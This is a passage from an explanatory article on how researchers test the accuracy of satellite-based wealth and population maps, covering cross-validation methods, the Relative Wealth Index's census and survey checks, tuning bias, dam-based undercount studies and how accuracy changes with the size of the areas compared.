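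Wadoux and colleagues (2021) replied in "Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy" that wide gaps make the test harder than the real task of mapping. Many places on a map are close to a training point, so the model can legitimately use nearby data to predict them. If a tester removes every nearby training point, the test measures how well the model predicts remote places and overstates the error for the map as a whole.

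The example at the start of this section shows how both sides can be right. Suppose 40% of the country's villages are in a locality with a training village and 60% are not. The mean squared error is 0.2 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, so over all villages it is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38, and the map's true R² is 0.62. If the survey's clusters are bunched together, random cross-validation tests only villages with close neighbours and gives an R² of 0.8. Spatial cross-validation with wide blocks gives 0.5.

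Training and test sites sometimes cannot be far enough apart to be fully independent. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) mapped nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, from 503 monitoring stations in Germany. The resemblance between stations was weak but extended to about 700 km. No other German station is that far from one in the middle of the country, so requiring full independence when testing there would leave no training data.

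Wadoux and colleagues recommend a probability sample instead, in which every place on the map has a known chance of selection. If a tester picks 400 of a map's 10,000 cells by lottery, each cell has a 4% chance of being measured. The mean squared error of the measured cells, averaged over all possible lotteries, equals the mean squared error of the whole map. This is true however strongly neighbours resemble each other, because the lottery alone decides which cells the tester measures. If some cells have a higher chance of selection than others, the tester divides each squared error by the cell's chance to correct for this.

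Hardly anyone disputes this, but measuring 400 randomly chosen places costs money, and many ecological maps rely on databases of observations that people made wherever they happened to be working. Wadoux and colleagues suggest random cross-validation as a possible fallback and advise against spatial cross-validation. But their own simulation showed that random cross-validation considerably overstates accuracy when the data are clustered, as Roberts and Ploton had found. Linnenbrink and colleagues report that several researchers have since cited Wadoux's paper to justify random splits. That justification holds only if their data resemble a random sample of the mapped area.

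### Matching the test distances to the map

Milà and colleagues proposed a way around the dispute in 2022. They argued that testers should consider where the model will make predictions as well as where the training points are. Their method, nearest-neighbour distance matching, is designed to put test points as far from the training data as the map's cells are.

The tester first measures the distance from every cell on the map to the nearest training point. Suppose a map has four cells, at distances of 1, 3, 6 and 10 km. The tester then tries a split and measures the distance from each test point to the nearest remaining training point. A random split of bunched data might give 1, 1, 2 and 2 km. Pairing the two lists from smallest to largest gives gaps of 0, 2, 4 and 8 km, which average 3.5 km. This average is called the Wasserstein distance. A split that holds out small groups of neighbouring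 points might give 2, 3, 5 and 9 km, which reduces the average gap to 0.75 km. Holding out very large blocks might give 10, 15, 20 and 30 km, with an average gap of 13.75 km. The tester uses the split with the smallest average gap for cross-validation.

This procedure is close to random cross-validation when the training points are spread randomly over the map, and closer to spatial cross-validation when they are clustered.

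Linnenbrink and colleagues compared the methods in a simulation published in May 2026, which extended one by Wadoux and colleagues that uses forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin. Because the "true" biomass in every cell was simulated, they could calculate the map's real error and check each method's estimate against it. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 28 predictors such as climate and satellite measurements. They placed the training points in four ways: at random across the area, with parts of it missed, in tight clusters, and entirely outside the region they were mapping. They repeated this 100 times.

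Random cross-validation worked when the training points were randomly placed. In the other designs, its test points were much closer to the training points than the map's cells were, so it tended to make the map look too accurate. In every design except the new region, spatial blocks put the test points farther from the training points than the map's cells were. They severely overstated the error when the training points were random or nearly so. Distance matching gave reliable estimates in the three designs where the training points lay within the mapped area.

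All three kinds of cross-validation overestimated the model's accuracy in the new region. Cross-validation can only test a model where someone has taken measurements, and nobody had taken any there. Holding out larger groups of points increases the test distances, but the test points still come from the old region, with its climate and vegetation. The new region had combinations of predictor values that were absent from the training data. A random forest predicts poorly in such places because each of its predictions is an average of training values. If the heaviest forest in the training data has 300 tonnes of biomass per hectare, the model can't predict 400 anywhere. Detecting these errors would require test points drawn at random from the new region.

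### Weighting the test errors

Distance is only one reason some places are harder to predict than others. In Germany, half of the air-quality stations that Brenning and Suesse used are in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution varies more in cities, and a linear model's errors had three times the variance there as in the countryside. A test that uses the stations without reweighting them mostly measures how well the model predicts for cities, although most of the mapped area is rural.

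Brenning and Suesse correct for this with target-weighted cross-validation, published in March 2026. They hold out one station at a time and also remove all training stations within a radius that varies at random from test to test. Some tests are therefore easy, with a training station nearby, and others are hard. For each test, they record the distance to the nearest remaining station and the place's class on each predictor, such as the most densely populated fifth. They do the same for every cell on the map. They then weight the tests so that the weighted share of tests in each class equals the share of map cells in that class. The estimated error is the weighted average of the squared test errors.

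In the village example, suppose a tester has run 100 tests, 90 in localities with a training village and 10 in localities without one. The unweighted mean squared error is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.23, which gives an R² of 0.77. On the map, only 40% of villages have a training village in their locality, so the tester gives the 90 tests a combined weight of 0.4 and the other 10 a combined weight of 0.6. The weighted error is 0.38, which gives the true R² of 0.62.

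This correction makes the estimate less precise, because more than half of it now depends on 10 tests. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 26, so the 100 weighted tests give about as precise an estimate as 26 equally weighted ones.

Brenning and Suesse checked the method on simulated maps with 200 observations each. They placed the observations at random, in ten clusters, or mostly towards one end of an environmental gradient. The unpredictable part of the variation grew fourfold along this gradient. Random cross-validation overestimated accuracy for the clustered and lopsided samples. Cross-validation with spatial blocks underestimated it, mainly for the random and lopsided samples. Matching distances removed the bias for the clustered samples but not for the lopsided ones. Weighting by both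 distance and position on the gradient nearly removed it in every case, as did a related method that estimates the weights with a classifier.

Linnenbrink and colleagues had found distance matching reliable when their sample missed part of the area. The two results probably differ because, in Brenning and Suesse's simulation, some kinds of places were harder to predict than others at the same distance from the training data. A split that matches only distances can't correct for too many tests in the easier places.

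In the German case, the weighted estimates of the typical error were usually 15–35% lower than the others (28–58% lower in mean squared error). Random cross-validation usually makes a model look better than it is, but here it made the model look worse because it over-represented cities. Spatial cross-validation also made the model look worse than it was. These results count against Parajuli and colleagues' idea of treating the two splits as bounds on the error. In Germany the best estimate was lower than both, and in the simulation of a new region the true error was higher than both.

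The German result is less certain than the simulated ones, because nobody knows the true error for the whole country. The effective sample size was only 63, so a small number of stations largely determined the estimate. Someone must also choose the predictors for the weighting. In the simulations with clustered samples, weighting by distance alone kept 80% of the effective sample size, but weighting by distance and four predictors in fine classes kept only 13%. The estimates remained accurate on average, but a single map has only one sample. Weighting also cannot make up for parts of the map that no test data resemble.

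### Marking where the test does not apply

Meyer and Pebesma (2021) suggest leaving such places out of the accuracy claim. Their method, the area of applicability, measures how much each place on the map differs from the training data, based on distance between predictor values instead of distance on the ground.

Suppose a model has two predictors, road density and night-time brightness, both standardised. A new place differs from the most similar training place by 3 units on road density and 4 on brightness, so the distance between them is √(3² + 4²), or 5. If the average distance between two training places is 2, the new place has a dissimilarity index of 5 / 2, or 2.5. In practice, the distance gives more weight to predictors that matter more to the model. The tester calculates the same index for every test place during cross-validation, using only the training places available in that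 round. If the test places had values up to about 1.2, that becomes the threshold. The new place is well above it, so the cross-validation score doesn't apply there.

The threshold depends on how the data are split. In random cross-validation, test places have very similar training places nearby, so the threshold is low and the area of applicability is small. Spatial splits produce a higher threshold and a larger area, but usually a lower score. A random-split R² of 0.8 and a spatial-split R² of 0.5 for the same map may therefore both be correct, with the 0.8 applying to a much smaller part of the map. In the Amazon simulation, cross-validation estimates agreed better with the true error when Linnenbrink and colleagues counted only places inside the area of applicability.

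The area of applicability method can't detect a change in how the predictors relate to the outcome. A model that has learned to treat metal roofs as a sign of wealth would overestimate the wealth of villages in a country where nearly every house has a metal roof, even though those villages would be inside the area of applicability.

### Making the test as hard as the intended use

All of these methods follow from the rule that the test places should be as difficult to predict as the places where people will use the map. The test overstates the map's accuracy there if its places are easier to predict, and understates it if they are harder. Because the difficulty can differ between uses, a map with several uses needs several tests.

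| Intended use of a wealth map | Test of similar difficulty |
|---|---|
| Describing where the average resident of a surveyed country lives | Random clusters, with the survey's weights |
| Comparing districts far from any surveyed cluster | Clusters held out with a wide buffer |
| Mapping an unsurveyed country that has surveyed neighbours | Leave-one-country-out |
| Mapping an unsurveyed country in an unsurveyed region | Leaving out a country together with its neighbours |

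For the average resident of a surveyed country, random cross-validation may be a fairer test of the RWI than its reputation suggests. The DHS is a probability sample of the population, so a held-out village is about as far from the other clusters as any village the survey might have drawn. For this purpose, the 70% figure is probably closer to the truth than 56%. It could still be somewhat too high, because Chi and colleagues also used cross-validation to tune the model. And the figure measures agreement with the DHS, which can differ from agreement with an independent survey.

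The same argument does not hold for the average cell, because survey clusters are concentrated where more people live. Most cells on the map hold few people, and many are far from any cluster. An agency that wants to find poor settlements in remote areas should expect accuracy closer to the spatial figure, or below it if the area is more remote than the places Chi and colleagues held out.

Of the three tests, leave-one-country-out best matches the task of predicting for the 79 countries without training clusters, but it is easier than the real task for some of them. When Chi and colleagues trained a model on each country separately and applied it to all the others, it generally did best in nearby and similar countries. Most countries with a DHS have neighbours with one too. For example, the leave-one-country-out model for Togo was trained on data from Benin, Ghana and Burkina Faso. A country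 surrounded by unsurveyed ones has no training data from its neighbours.

Chi and colleagues related the size of the model's errors in surveyed villages to characteristics of the places. The error rose by 0.085 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the distance to the closest other surveyed country, so doubling that distance adds about 0.06, on a scale where households' scores have a standard deviation of 1. They estimate that the average error in Angola is 0.37. The characteristics are only loosely related to the errors, together explaining 9% of the variation in spatial cross-validation.

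They also ran a stricter version of leave-one-country-out. They scored how different each pair of countries was in area, population, income per person, inequality and a few other respects, then trained the model for each test country only on countries that differed from it by at least a minimum score. The errors grew as they raised the minimum. The results with the highest minimums are the best guide to how well the model would predict for an unsurveyed country unlike any surveyed one, though they may still be too favourable.

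## Can a model pass cross-validation and still be overfitted to its training survey?

A model can pass cross-validation and still be overfitted to its training survey, and no way of splitting that survey will reveal it. The same organisation picked the held-out and training villages from the same list of places, visited them in the same period and asked the same questions. If the model learns a quirk of the survey as though it were a fact about the world, the same quirk in the held-out villages raises its score. Leaving out a whole country removes that country's survey from training, but the remaining surveys still use the DHS questionnaire and sampling method.

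Suppose a survey's measurement for a village is

y = w + b + e

where w is the village's true wealth, b is an error that the survey repeats in every village of a certain kind, and e is random error from interviewing only a few dozen households. The features reveal what kind of village it is, so a model can learn to predict w + b. It can't predict e in a village it has not trained on.

Cross-validation compares predictions with the survey's own measurements, so it penalises a model for memorising random errors but rewards it for learning systematic ones. If the survey rates all villages without mains electricity 0.4 too low, a model that copies this mistake has a cross-validated mean squared error in those villages 0.16 lower than a model that predicts their true wealth, so a tester who relied on cross-validation would choose the wrong model.

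### Definition, places, date and noise

A model can learn a survey's definition of wealth. The fifteen DHS items behind the RWI include electricity, a refrigerator, a toilet and a roof, but not land or livestock, so a herding village with hundreds of cattle and no power line scores as poor. Suppose possessions and housing account for 70% of the variation in village wealth, and land and livestock, which are unrelated to them, account for the other 30%. A model that explains 70% of the variation in the DHS index then explains 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the variation in wealth. Cross-validation on the DHS index would still give 70%, because the index leaves out land and livestock.

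A model also learns only from places the survey could have reached. DHS organisers draw clusters from census files, so a settlement that grew up after the census may have no chance of selection. Surveyors also avoid dangerous areas, such as Borno State in Nigeria's 2018–19 government survey. These places are missing from both the training and the held-out data.

The survey's date causes trouble when the labels and features come from different years. The RWI's labels for Indonesia come from a 2002–03 survey, while most of its features date from 2018. A village that gained a phone tower in 2010 appears in the training data with the tower but with its wealth from before the tower was built. A model trained on many such villages would learn that towers indicate less wealth than they do now. The held-out Indonesian villages have the same fifteen-year mismatch, so this error does not lower the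 cross-validation score.

Cross-validation is designed to catch only one of the four problems, noise, and it does so when researchers test a single model once. It works less well when they compare many models on the same held-out villages and keep the most accurate one, because part of that model's advantage comes from matching those villages' random errors by chance.

### Testing the RWI against censuses

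Chi and colleagues compared their map with censuses to rule out overfitting to the DHS. They used every country in IPUMS, an international archive of census records, that had public records, complete asset data and a census since 2000. This gave them 15 countries and 27 million people, 11 million of them in Mexico.

In each country, they scored households on the 13 assets in the census records, using the first principal component, as the DHS does. They averaged these scores within each second-level administrative unit, roughly a district, and averaged the RWI over the same unit, giving more weight to cells with more people. Of the 1,003 units, 979 had wealth data and contained the centre of at least one RWI cell. They then fitted a straight line, weighted by population, between the two averages. The RWI explained 72% of the variation in census wealth across all 979 units, and 86% on average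 when they fitted a separate line for each country.

The pooled figure is lower because the census scores have no common scale, and the average household scores zero in every country. But the RWI's averages can differ between countries because Chi and colleagues did not rescale the finished map separately for each country.

This difference alone can greatly lower a good map's r². Suppose three districts in each of two countries have census scores of −1, 0 and 1. A map gives them −1, 0 and 1 in one country and 0, 1 and 2 in the other. Its r² is 1 within each country but 0.73 for the six districts together. The map could be right that the second country is richer, but a census index that averages zero in every country can't confirm it. For a map of wealth relative to the rest of the country, 86% is therefore the fairer figure.

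Both figures are higher than the 56–70% from cross-validation, but this doesn't mean the map predicts censuses better than it predicts the DHS. Districts are much larger than survey clusters, and each census average is based on about 27,000 people, so it contains far less random error than a cluster average.

The census test is good evidence that the map has not simply memorised noise. Different interviewers collected the census data from different households, so random errors in DHS clusters would not reappear in census averages.

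The test provides much weaker evidence about the definition of wealth, because the census index uses 13 of the 15 DHS items and combines them by the same method. A herding village would therefore look poor in the census index as well.

The census and the DHS may also have missed the same places. In every country with both, the census came two to fourteen years before the DHS, so DHS organisers could have drawn their clusters from it. If they did, a settlement missing from the census would be missing from both the training data and the test data.

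Because the censuses came before the DHS, the test also can't show how well the map describes a country in the years after its DHS. Chi and colleagues found no sign that the map matches a census better when the census and the DHS are closer in time. In Haiti and Senegal, where the gap is 13 years or more, the RWI explained 96% and 95% of the variation. In Rwanda and Tanzania, where the gap is two to four years, the RWI explained 82%. Eleven countries are too few to settle whether the gap matters, and they differ in many other ways.

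### Eleven of the fifteen countries had supplied training data

The model was not trained on the censuses, but 11 of the 15 census countries also appear in Chi and colleagues' list of training surveys. The other four are Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama and Venezuela.

| Census country | DHS data in training? | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Benin, Dominican Republic, Haiti, Honduras, Lesotho, Rwanda, Senegal, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia | Yes | 89% on average |
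| Nicaragua | No | 94% |
| Panama | No | 90% |
| Mexico | No | 80% |
| Venezuela | No | 54% |

The four countries without training data average 80%. Without Venezuela they average 88%, about as good as the countries with training data. This is the best evidence in the census test against overfitting to particular national surveys.

Venezuela's low score is hard to interpret because its census dates from 2001, and its economy collapsed between then and 2018, the year of most of the RWI's features. The map could be wrong, or it could be fairly accurate for a country that had changed since the census. An old census doesn't always lower the score. Honduras's census also dates from 2001, and the RWI explained 93% of its variation.

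Each of the four countries also borders at least one country whose DHS was in the training data: Mexico borders Guatemala, Nicaragua borders Honduras, Panama borders Colombia, and Venezuela borders Colombia and Guyana. The census test therefore provides little evidence of how accurate the model would be in an unsurveyed country in an unsurveyed region.

Chi and colleagues trained their model on data from all three countries where they made their finest-scale comparisons. Togo supplied 330 clusters from 2013–14, Kenya 1,585 from 2014 and Nigeria 1,359 from 2018, though the article's illustration of the method gives 899 for Nigeria. Chi and colleagues point out that nothing about the training was specific to Togo, since they used a single model for all countries. But the training data included Togo's clusters, and a household in the government's later survey could be close to one of them or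 even inside it. Testing against a separate survey therefore avoids the shared questionnaire but not the similarity between neighbours. Training the model on the other 55 countries and then comparing its predictions for Togo with the government's survey would avoid both.

### Testing the map on GDP in rich countries

Chi and colleagues' test on 30 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, changed more things at once. None of the 30 had supplied training data. The test figures came from national statistical offices and measured GDP per person instead of household assets.

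To compare the RWI with GDP, Chi and colleagues converted it into dollars. They ranked the cells within each country and assigned each rank a dollar value from an assumed distribution of income. The World Bank's figure for GDP per person set the average of this distribution, and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, set its spread. They then averaged the dollar values over 1,540 regions. The estimates explained 59% of the variation across all regions and 50% on average within countries.

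The 59% overstates what the map itself contributes, and the 50% is a better measure. Some of the variation across all regions is between richer and poorer countries, and the estimates capture it because Chi and colleagues supplied each country's average themselves.

Chi and colleagues attribute the fitted line's slope of 1.35 to the World Bank's national figures. Those figures have a slope of 1.66 when plotted against the OECD's regional averages, so the disagreement between the two official sources is large enough to account for the fitted line's slope.

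Regional GDP is an awkward measure to test a wealth map against, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge. It counts output where people produce it, so an oil terminal or a business district full of commuters can raise a region's GDP without making its residents richer. The 50% therefore reflects both the map's errors and real differences between output and household wealth, and the test can't separate them.

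### How independent is each test?

A test can be independent of the training data in some respects and not in others. The table lists the main tests of the RWI and what was new in each compared with the training data.

| Test | Country absent from training? | Data from another organisation? | Different definition of wealth? | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | No | No | No | 70% |
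| Leave-one-country-out | Yes | No | No | Between 56% and 70% |
| Censuses, 11 countries | No | Yes | Hardly | 89% |
| Censuses, 4 countries | Yes | Yes | Hardly | 80% |
| Government surveys in Togo and Nigeria | No | Yes | Hardly | 76% and 50% |
| GiveDirectly's survey in Kenya | No | Yes | Partly | 21% |
| GDP in 30 OECD countries | Yes | Yes | Yes | 50% |

The tests can't be ranked by difficulty from these percentages, because the areas compared range from single cells to whole provinces. But neither of the two tests that used a different definition of wealth gave more than 50%. The other tests compared the map with something close to the DHS's list of possessions, and most gave 70% or more, although the Nigerian survey gave only 50%. The map therefore predicts that kind of wealth fairly well, but there is much less evidence about how well it predicts food, income or land.

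Only the GDP test has a "yes" in all three columns, but it covered countries that don't need the map. A more useful test would use consumption data from a poor country that the model was not trained on.

### Choosing the winner and reporting its score

Chi and colleagues used cross-validation to tune the depth of their trees. They tried seven depth limits with each of five values of a setting that prevents very small groups, and kept the best of the 35 combinations.

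Suppose all 35 combinations are equally good, each with an R² of 0.60 on unlimited new data. On one set of held-out villages, their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 35 will typically be about 2.1 standard deviations above the average. The researcher would then report 0.62, but the same combination would score about 0.60 on a new set of villages.

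| Equally good models tried | Expected best score, luck of 0.01 | Expected best score, luck of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 35 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The real bias is usually smaller than this, because similar settings produce similar models whose scores rise and fall together. It is largest where data are scarce. Senegal's DHS has 214 clusters, so each round of Chi and colleagues' spatial cross-validation would test a Senegalese model on about 21 of them. Averaging over many countries doesn't remove the bias if researchers choose settings separately in each one, because the best score in every country is then partly due to chance.

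Linnenbrink and colleagues say that using cross-validation both to choose a model and to judge it is a form of data leakage, because information from the test gets into the model. They report that most ecological and geoscience studies choose models by cross-validation alone, and that many also take their final accuracy figure from it. They prefer a separate test set but accept that researchers with little data may have to compromise.

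Nested cross-validation avoids the compromise by doing more computing. The researcher holds out one fifth of the villages, runs an ordinary cross-validation on the other four fifths to choose the settings, trains a model with those settings and tests it once on the held-out fifth. Repeating this for each fifth scores every village with a model chosen without that village's data. With 35 combinations of settings and five folds at both levels, this takes 880 training runs instead of 175.

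For the RWI, the bias is probably a point or two at most. It can't have raised the census score, because Chi and colleagues chose their settings without the census data.

Overfitting is harder to measure when many research teams tune their models on the same DHS clusters. Each team adopts the image features and network designs that scored well in earlier papers, then publishes if its own score is higher. Together, the teams are searching for the model that scores best on one set of villages, and nobody counts how many models they have tried. New surveys would provide a fresh test, but few are now on the way.

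### An automated search in 2026

Software can now run such a search without a research team. *Planetary Prediction Engine* (Ma, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system that builds a predictive map from a request in plain English. Language models look for relevant data on the web, combine them with satellite features and try several families of models.

The system is designed to keep model selection separate from testing. The part that trains models can't fetch or alter data. It receives separate training and test sets, and compares candidates on validation data taken from the training set. It can split off the validation data at random, by geographic area or by threefold cross-validation. If the validation score is negative or far below the training score, the system discards the model and starts again once, with tighter limits on complexity. A filter called the Feature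 Gate should exclude any input that is a component or consequence of the target, comes from the same survey, or dates from after the target.

The published results don't always follow the design. In Nigeria, the system estimated the share of households with poor or borderline diets. It trained on monthly World Food Programme data from 30 states and made estimates for local government areas, the units below states. Ma and colleagues report an R² of 66.1%, compared with 31.5% for a baseline that used only the season and the year. They also write that the system uses its final combination of inputs because that combination had the highest R², and that adding more data lowered it. The 66.1% is therefore the best score found in a search, rather than the chosen model's score on data outside that search.

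Luck in the search can't explain a 35-point lead over the baseline. But it might explain part of the lead over a simpler model, which added only vegetation data to the baseline and reached 60.1%. The two models' 95% intervals are 55.9–72.8% and 40.3–72.8%, and neither accounts for the search.

Ma and colleagues also ran a cleaner check, using estimates for 581 local areas that they had withheld from training. The model's average error on these was 10.0 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the baseline. The withheld estimates are not fully independent, because they came from a statistical model that spreads survey answers over small areas, apparently using the same interviews that supplied the state figures.

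The Feature Gate seems to have failed in one of the American tests. When the system added census data to its satellite and population features, R² for a government score of social vulnerability rose from 0.48 to 0.68. The added data included counts of people in poverty, householders over 65, single mothers, households with limited English and households without a car. The US emergency agency FEMA takes this score from an index that health officials calculate from census data on the same characteristics. A model given the inputs to an index can reproduce it anywhere, including in places held out from training, so cross-validation would not reveal the problem however the map was split.

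Ma and colleagues' forecasts of the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo had the clearest separation between training and test data, because the test weeks came after the training weeks. The system's ten highest-risk zones each week included 15 of the 18 zones that the virus newly reached. A version with fewer inputs found 14, and the published forecasts they used for comparison found about 13. With only 18 zones to predict, a difference of one zone can change which version looks best.

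### Counting the people whom dams displaced

Population maps have a similar problem. Most mapmakers divide a district's census total among small cells, putting more people where satellites detect buildings, roads or lights. The cells therefore always add up to the census total. If a map gives a valley 2,000 people too few and a nearby town in the same district 2,000 too many, a comparison with the district's census count will show no error.

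*Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) compares five global population maps with independent counts of the people who lived on land before it was flooded by 307 dam projects in 35 countries. These counts exist because a government that builds a large dam has to move the people who live where the reservoir will be, and the number of people is recorded.

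All five maps showed fewer people than were reported. The bias, or the difference as a percentage of the reported count, ranged from −53% for WorldPop to −84% for GHS-POP. At those rates, WorldPop would show 470 of every 1,000 people reported displaced by a dam, and GHS-POP would show 160.

These results led to headlines about uncounted people, and ScienceAlert reported that there could be billions of them. The study can't support that claim, because it tested where the maps put people, not how many the censuses had counted. Aalto University later added a note to its press release in which the researchers, who work there, say that the study gives no figure for the world total and that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted.

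Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted?*, make the same distinction. They call the study valuable but argue that the maps misplace people more than they leave them out. They also object that the dates of the maps and the resettlements don't always match. If families left the valley in 1998, a map of the year 2000 is correct if it shows the valley nearly empty.

The mapmakers rejected the study's conclusion more firmly in a formal reply by Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, who include makers of WorldPop, GHS-POP and LandScan, a third map in the study. According to WorldPop's summary of the reply, the study's flawed research design made local anomalies in the data look like a general undercount.

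The choice of sites could produce a bias even in a map with no overall undercount. Suppose a district has 20 valleys, ten with 100 people each and ten with none, and the mapmakers can't tell which are which. They give every valley 50 people, so the district's total of 1,000 is correct. If a tester then uses only dams that displaced someone, the test leaves out the empty valleys, where the map is 50 people too high, and includes only valleys where it is 50 too low. The measured bias is −50%, close to the smallest that Láng-Ritter and colleagues found.

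The 307 reservoirs therefore can't represent the world's countryside. This doesn't prove that site selection caused the result, and site selection probably couldn't explain a bias of −84%. The study supports the conclusion that these maps were badly wrong about particular valleys, an error that the district totals could not have revealed. For an agency planning food deliveries to one of those valleys, it matters little whether the census missed the residents or the map put them somewhere else.

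## Why does reported accuracy change with the size of the areas compared?

A population map can be right about a district's total and badly wrong about a valley inside it. The same is true of wealth maps, so reported accuracy depends on whether testers compare districts, villages or single cells. Chi and colleagues tested the RWI on both cells and larger areas in Togo and Nigeria. In both countries, accuracy was higher for the larger areas, although the map was the same.

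### The same map at two sizes

In 2018–19, Togo's government interviewed a nationally representative sample of 6,172 households in 922 of the map's 2.4 km cells and recorded each household's exact location. Chi and colleagues calculated a wealth index for each household from about 20 questions on assets. They averaged this index within each cell and fitted a straight line between the averages and the RWI, which explained 76% of the variation. When they averaged both the survey index and the RWI within each of 260 cantons and fitted a new line, the RWI explained 84%.

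They repeated the test with a Nigerian government survey of 22,104 households. The RWI explained 50% of the variation across 2,446 cells and 71% across local government areas, the units below states. They give the number of these areas as 774, the national total, but the survey left out Borno State, so they must have compared slightly fewer.

| | Togo | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Households interviewed per cell, on average | 6.7 | 9.0 |
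| Variation explained, by cell | 76% | 50% |
| Surveyed cells per larger area, on average | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Variation explained, by larger area | 84% | 71% |

When Chi and colleagues changed only the size of the areas over which they averaged the survey and the map, the unexplained share of the variation fell by a third in Togo and by two-fifths in Nigeria.

### Why averaging changes R²

A cell's wealth is the average of its district plus the cell's own difference from that average. The map's error divides in the same way. Part of it is common to every cell in a district, as when the map rates a whole mining region too low, and the rest belongs to the single cell. The survey adds noise, because it interviews only a few households in each cell. Five variances describe the situation:

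- B is the variance of true wealth between districts.
- W is the variance of true wealth among cells within a district.
- b is the variance of the map's error that all cells in a district share.
- w is the variance of the map's error that differs from cell to cell.
- N is the variance of the survey noise in one cell's average.

If these parts are independent of each other, a test that compares single cells gives

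R² (cells) = 1 − (b + w + N) / (B + W + N)

Now suppose that the tester averages n cells in every district before comparing. Errors that differ from cell to cell partly cancel. The average of ten independent errors, each with a variance of 0.2, has a variance of 0.02. The shared error doesn't cancel, because all ten cells have it. Real differences between cells shrink just as cell errors do, while real differences between districts remain:

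R² (districts) = 1 − [b + (w + N)/n] / [B + (W + N)/n]

When cells are averaged into larger areas, both the error and the variation to be explained get smaller, so R² can rise or fall. For example, two maps might cover a country where true wealth has a variance of 0.5 between districts and 0.5 within them, with ten cells in each district and survey noise of 0.2 per cell.

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
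| Error shared by a district (b) | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Error of the single cell (w) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| R² by cell | 1 − 0.5/1.2 = 0.58 | 1 − 0.5/1.2 = 0.58 |
| R² by district | 1 − 0.14/0.57 = 0.75 | 1 − 0.275/0.57 = 0.52 |
| R² within districts | 1 − 0.4/0.7 = 0.43 | 1 − 0.25/0.7 = 0.64 |

The last row compares each cell only with others in its own district, so it uses just w, W and N. The two maps would look equally good to a tester who compared cells, but averaging the cells into districts would make Map A look much better and Map B look worse.

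An agency that divides its budget among districts should choose Map A. Map B is better for an agency that already works in one district and has to pick villages there, because it explains 64% of the measured differences between cells, compared with 43% for Map A. If the second agency compared the maps by their accuracy at the district level, it would choose the wrong one.

Averaging cells raises R² when a map explains a larger share of the variation between districts than of the measured variation within them, and lowers it in the opposite case. Map A explains 80% of the true variation between districts (1 − 0.1/0.5) and 43% of the measured variation within them. Its R² by cell is the average of these two figures, weighted by the amount of variation at each level, which is 0.5 between districts and 0.7 within them. Averaging ten cells cuts the second weight from 0.7 to 0.07, so the score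 moves towards 80%. Map B's score moves towards 50%, the share of the variation between districts that it explains.

| Cells averaged per district | 1 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Map B | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Wealth maps usually behave like Map A. Several of the RWI's features, such as rainfall and elevation, hardly differ between neighbouring cells, so they help to distinguish regions more than villages. Because the DHS shifts its coordinates, Chi and colleagues also had to train on features averaged over several cells, which blurs local detail. Survey noise lowers a map's measured accuracy mainly within districts, because averaging over a whole district removes most of the noise.

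Comparing larger areas can raise reported accuracy only slightly. The model by Marty and Duhaut explained 55% of the variation in wealth among survey clusters in the average country and 59% among districts. That would happen if most districts contained only one or two clusters, leaving little to average, or if the model's errors were mostly shared across whole districts. The range across countries widened from 14–85% for clusters to 0–93% for districts, so the figure must have fallen in at least one country.

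### What the Togolese and Nigerian figures imply

The same reasoning, applied to the two published figures for each country, gives a rough idea of how well the RWI separates cells within the same larger area. Suppose that half of the measured variation among cells lies between the larger areas, that every larger area has the average number of surveyed cells, and that one straight line relates the RWI to the survey at both levels. Then the RWI explained about 90% of the differences between larger areas in both countries. Within larger areas, it explained about 62% of the measured differences in Togo and about 10% in Nigeria.

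The share of one half is a guess. If the share is anywhere between 40% and 60%, the figure is 56–65% within cantons in Togo and 20% or less within Nigerian local government areas. Nigeria's 71% would then come almost entirely from telling richer areas from poorer ones.

The Nigerian figure is low partly because of the survey. Burke and colleagues point out that households often differ greatly within a village, so an average over nine of them can be far from the village's true average. The map may be more accurate within Nigerian districts than a comparison with so few households can show.

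Accuracy figures for large areas also depend on which cells the survey visited. Chi and colleagues averaged the RWI over all the cells in each area, but the survey had visited only a few of them. Nigeria has about 159,000 cells, or about 206 per local government area, and the survey covered an average of three per area. If those three are richer than the rest, the survey's average will differ from the map's even if the map is right.

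### Averaging only the predictions

Chi and colleagues also tested the map against the wealth of individual households, and here accuracy was lower with larger areas. In Togo, the map explained 60% of the variation in household wealth when they gave each household the RWI of its cell, and 56% when they gave each household the average RWI of its canton. In Nigeria, the share fell from 53% with cells to 51% with wards.

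The canton comparison averaged both the map and the survey by canton, which removed differences between households in the same canton from the test. The household comparison averaged only the map, so those differences remained, but the map gave every household in a canton the same value and couldn't explain why they differed.

The Nigerian figure is slightly higher for households (53%) than for cells (50%), which averaging alone would not produce. The household calculation uses the survey's household weights, while the cell calculation weights each cell by its population.

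A fine map is therefore more useful for reaching households than a coarse one of similar quality, even though the fine map's published R² may be lower. Chi and colleagues also assigned each Nigerian household the average wealth of its state in the DHS. These state averages explained 37% of the variation in household wealth, compared with 53% for the RWI's cells.

*Strengths and limitations of relative wealth indices derived from big data* reports a similar result for Indonesia. It measures the chance that a randomly chosen poor household lives in an area that the RWI ranks as poorer than the area of a randomly chosen non-poor household. Ranking areas at random would score 0.5. The RWI scored 0.72 when the areas were provinces and 0.79 when they were regencies, the smaller units within provinces.

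### The choice of units in older research

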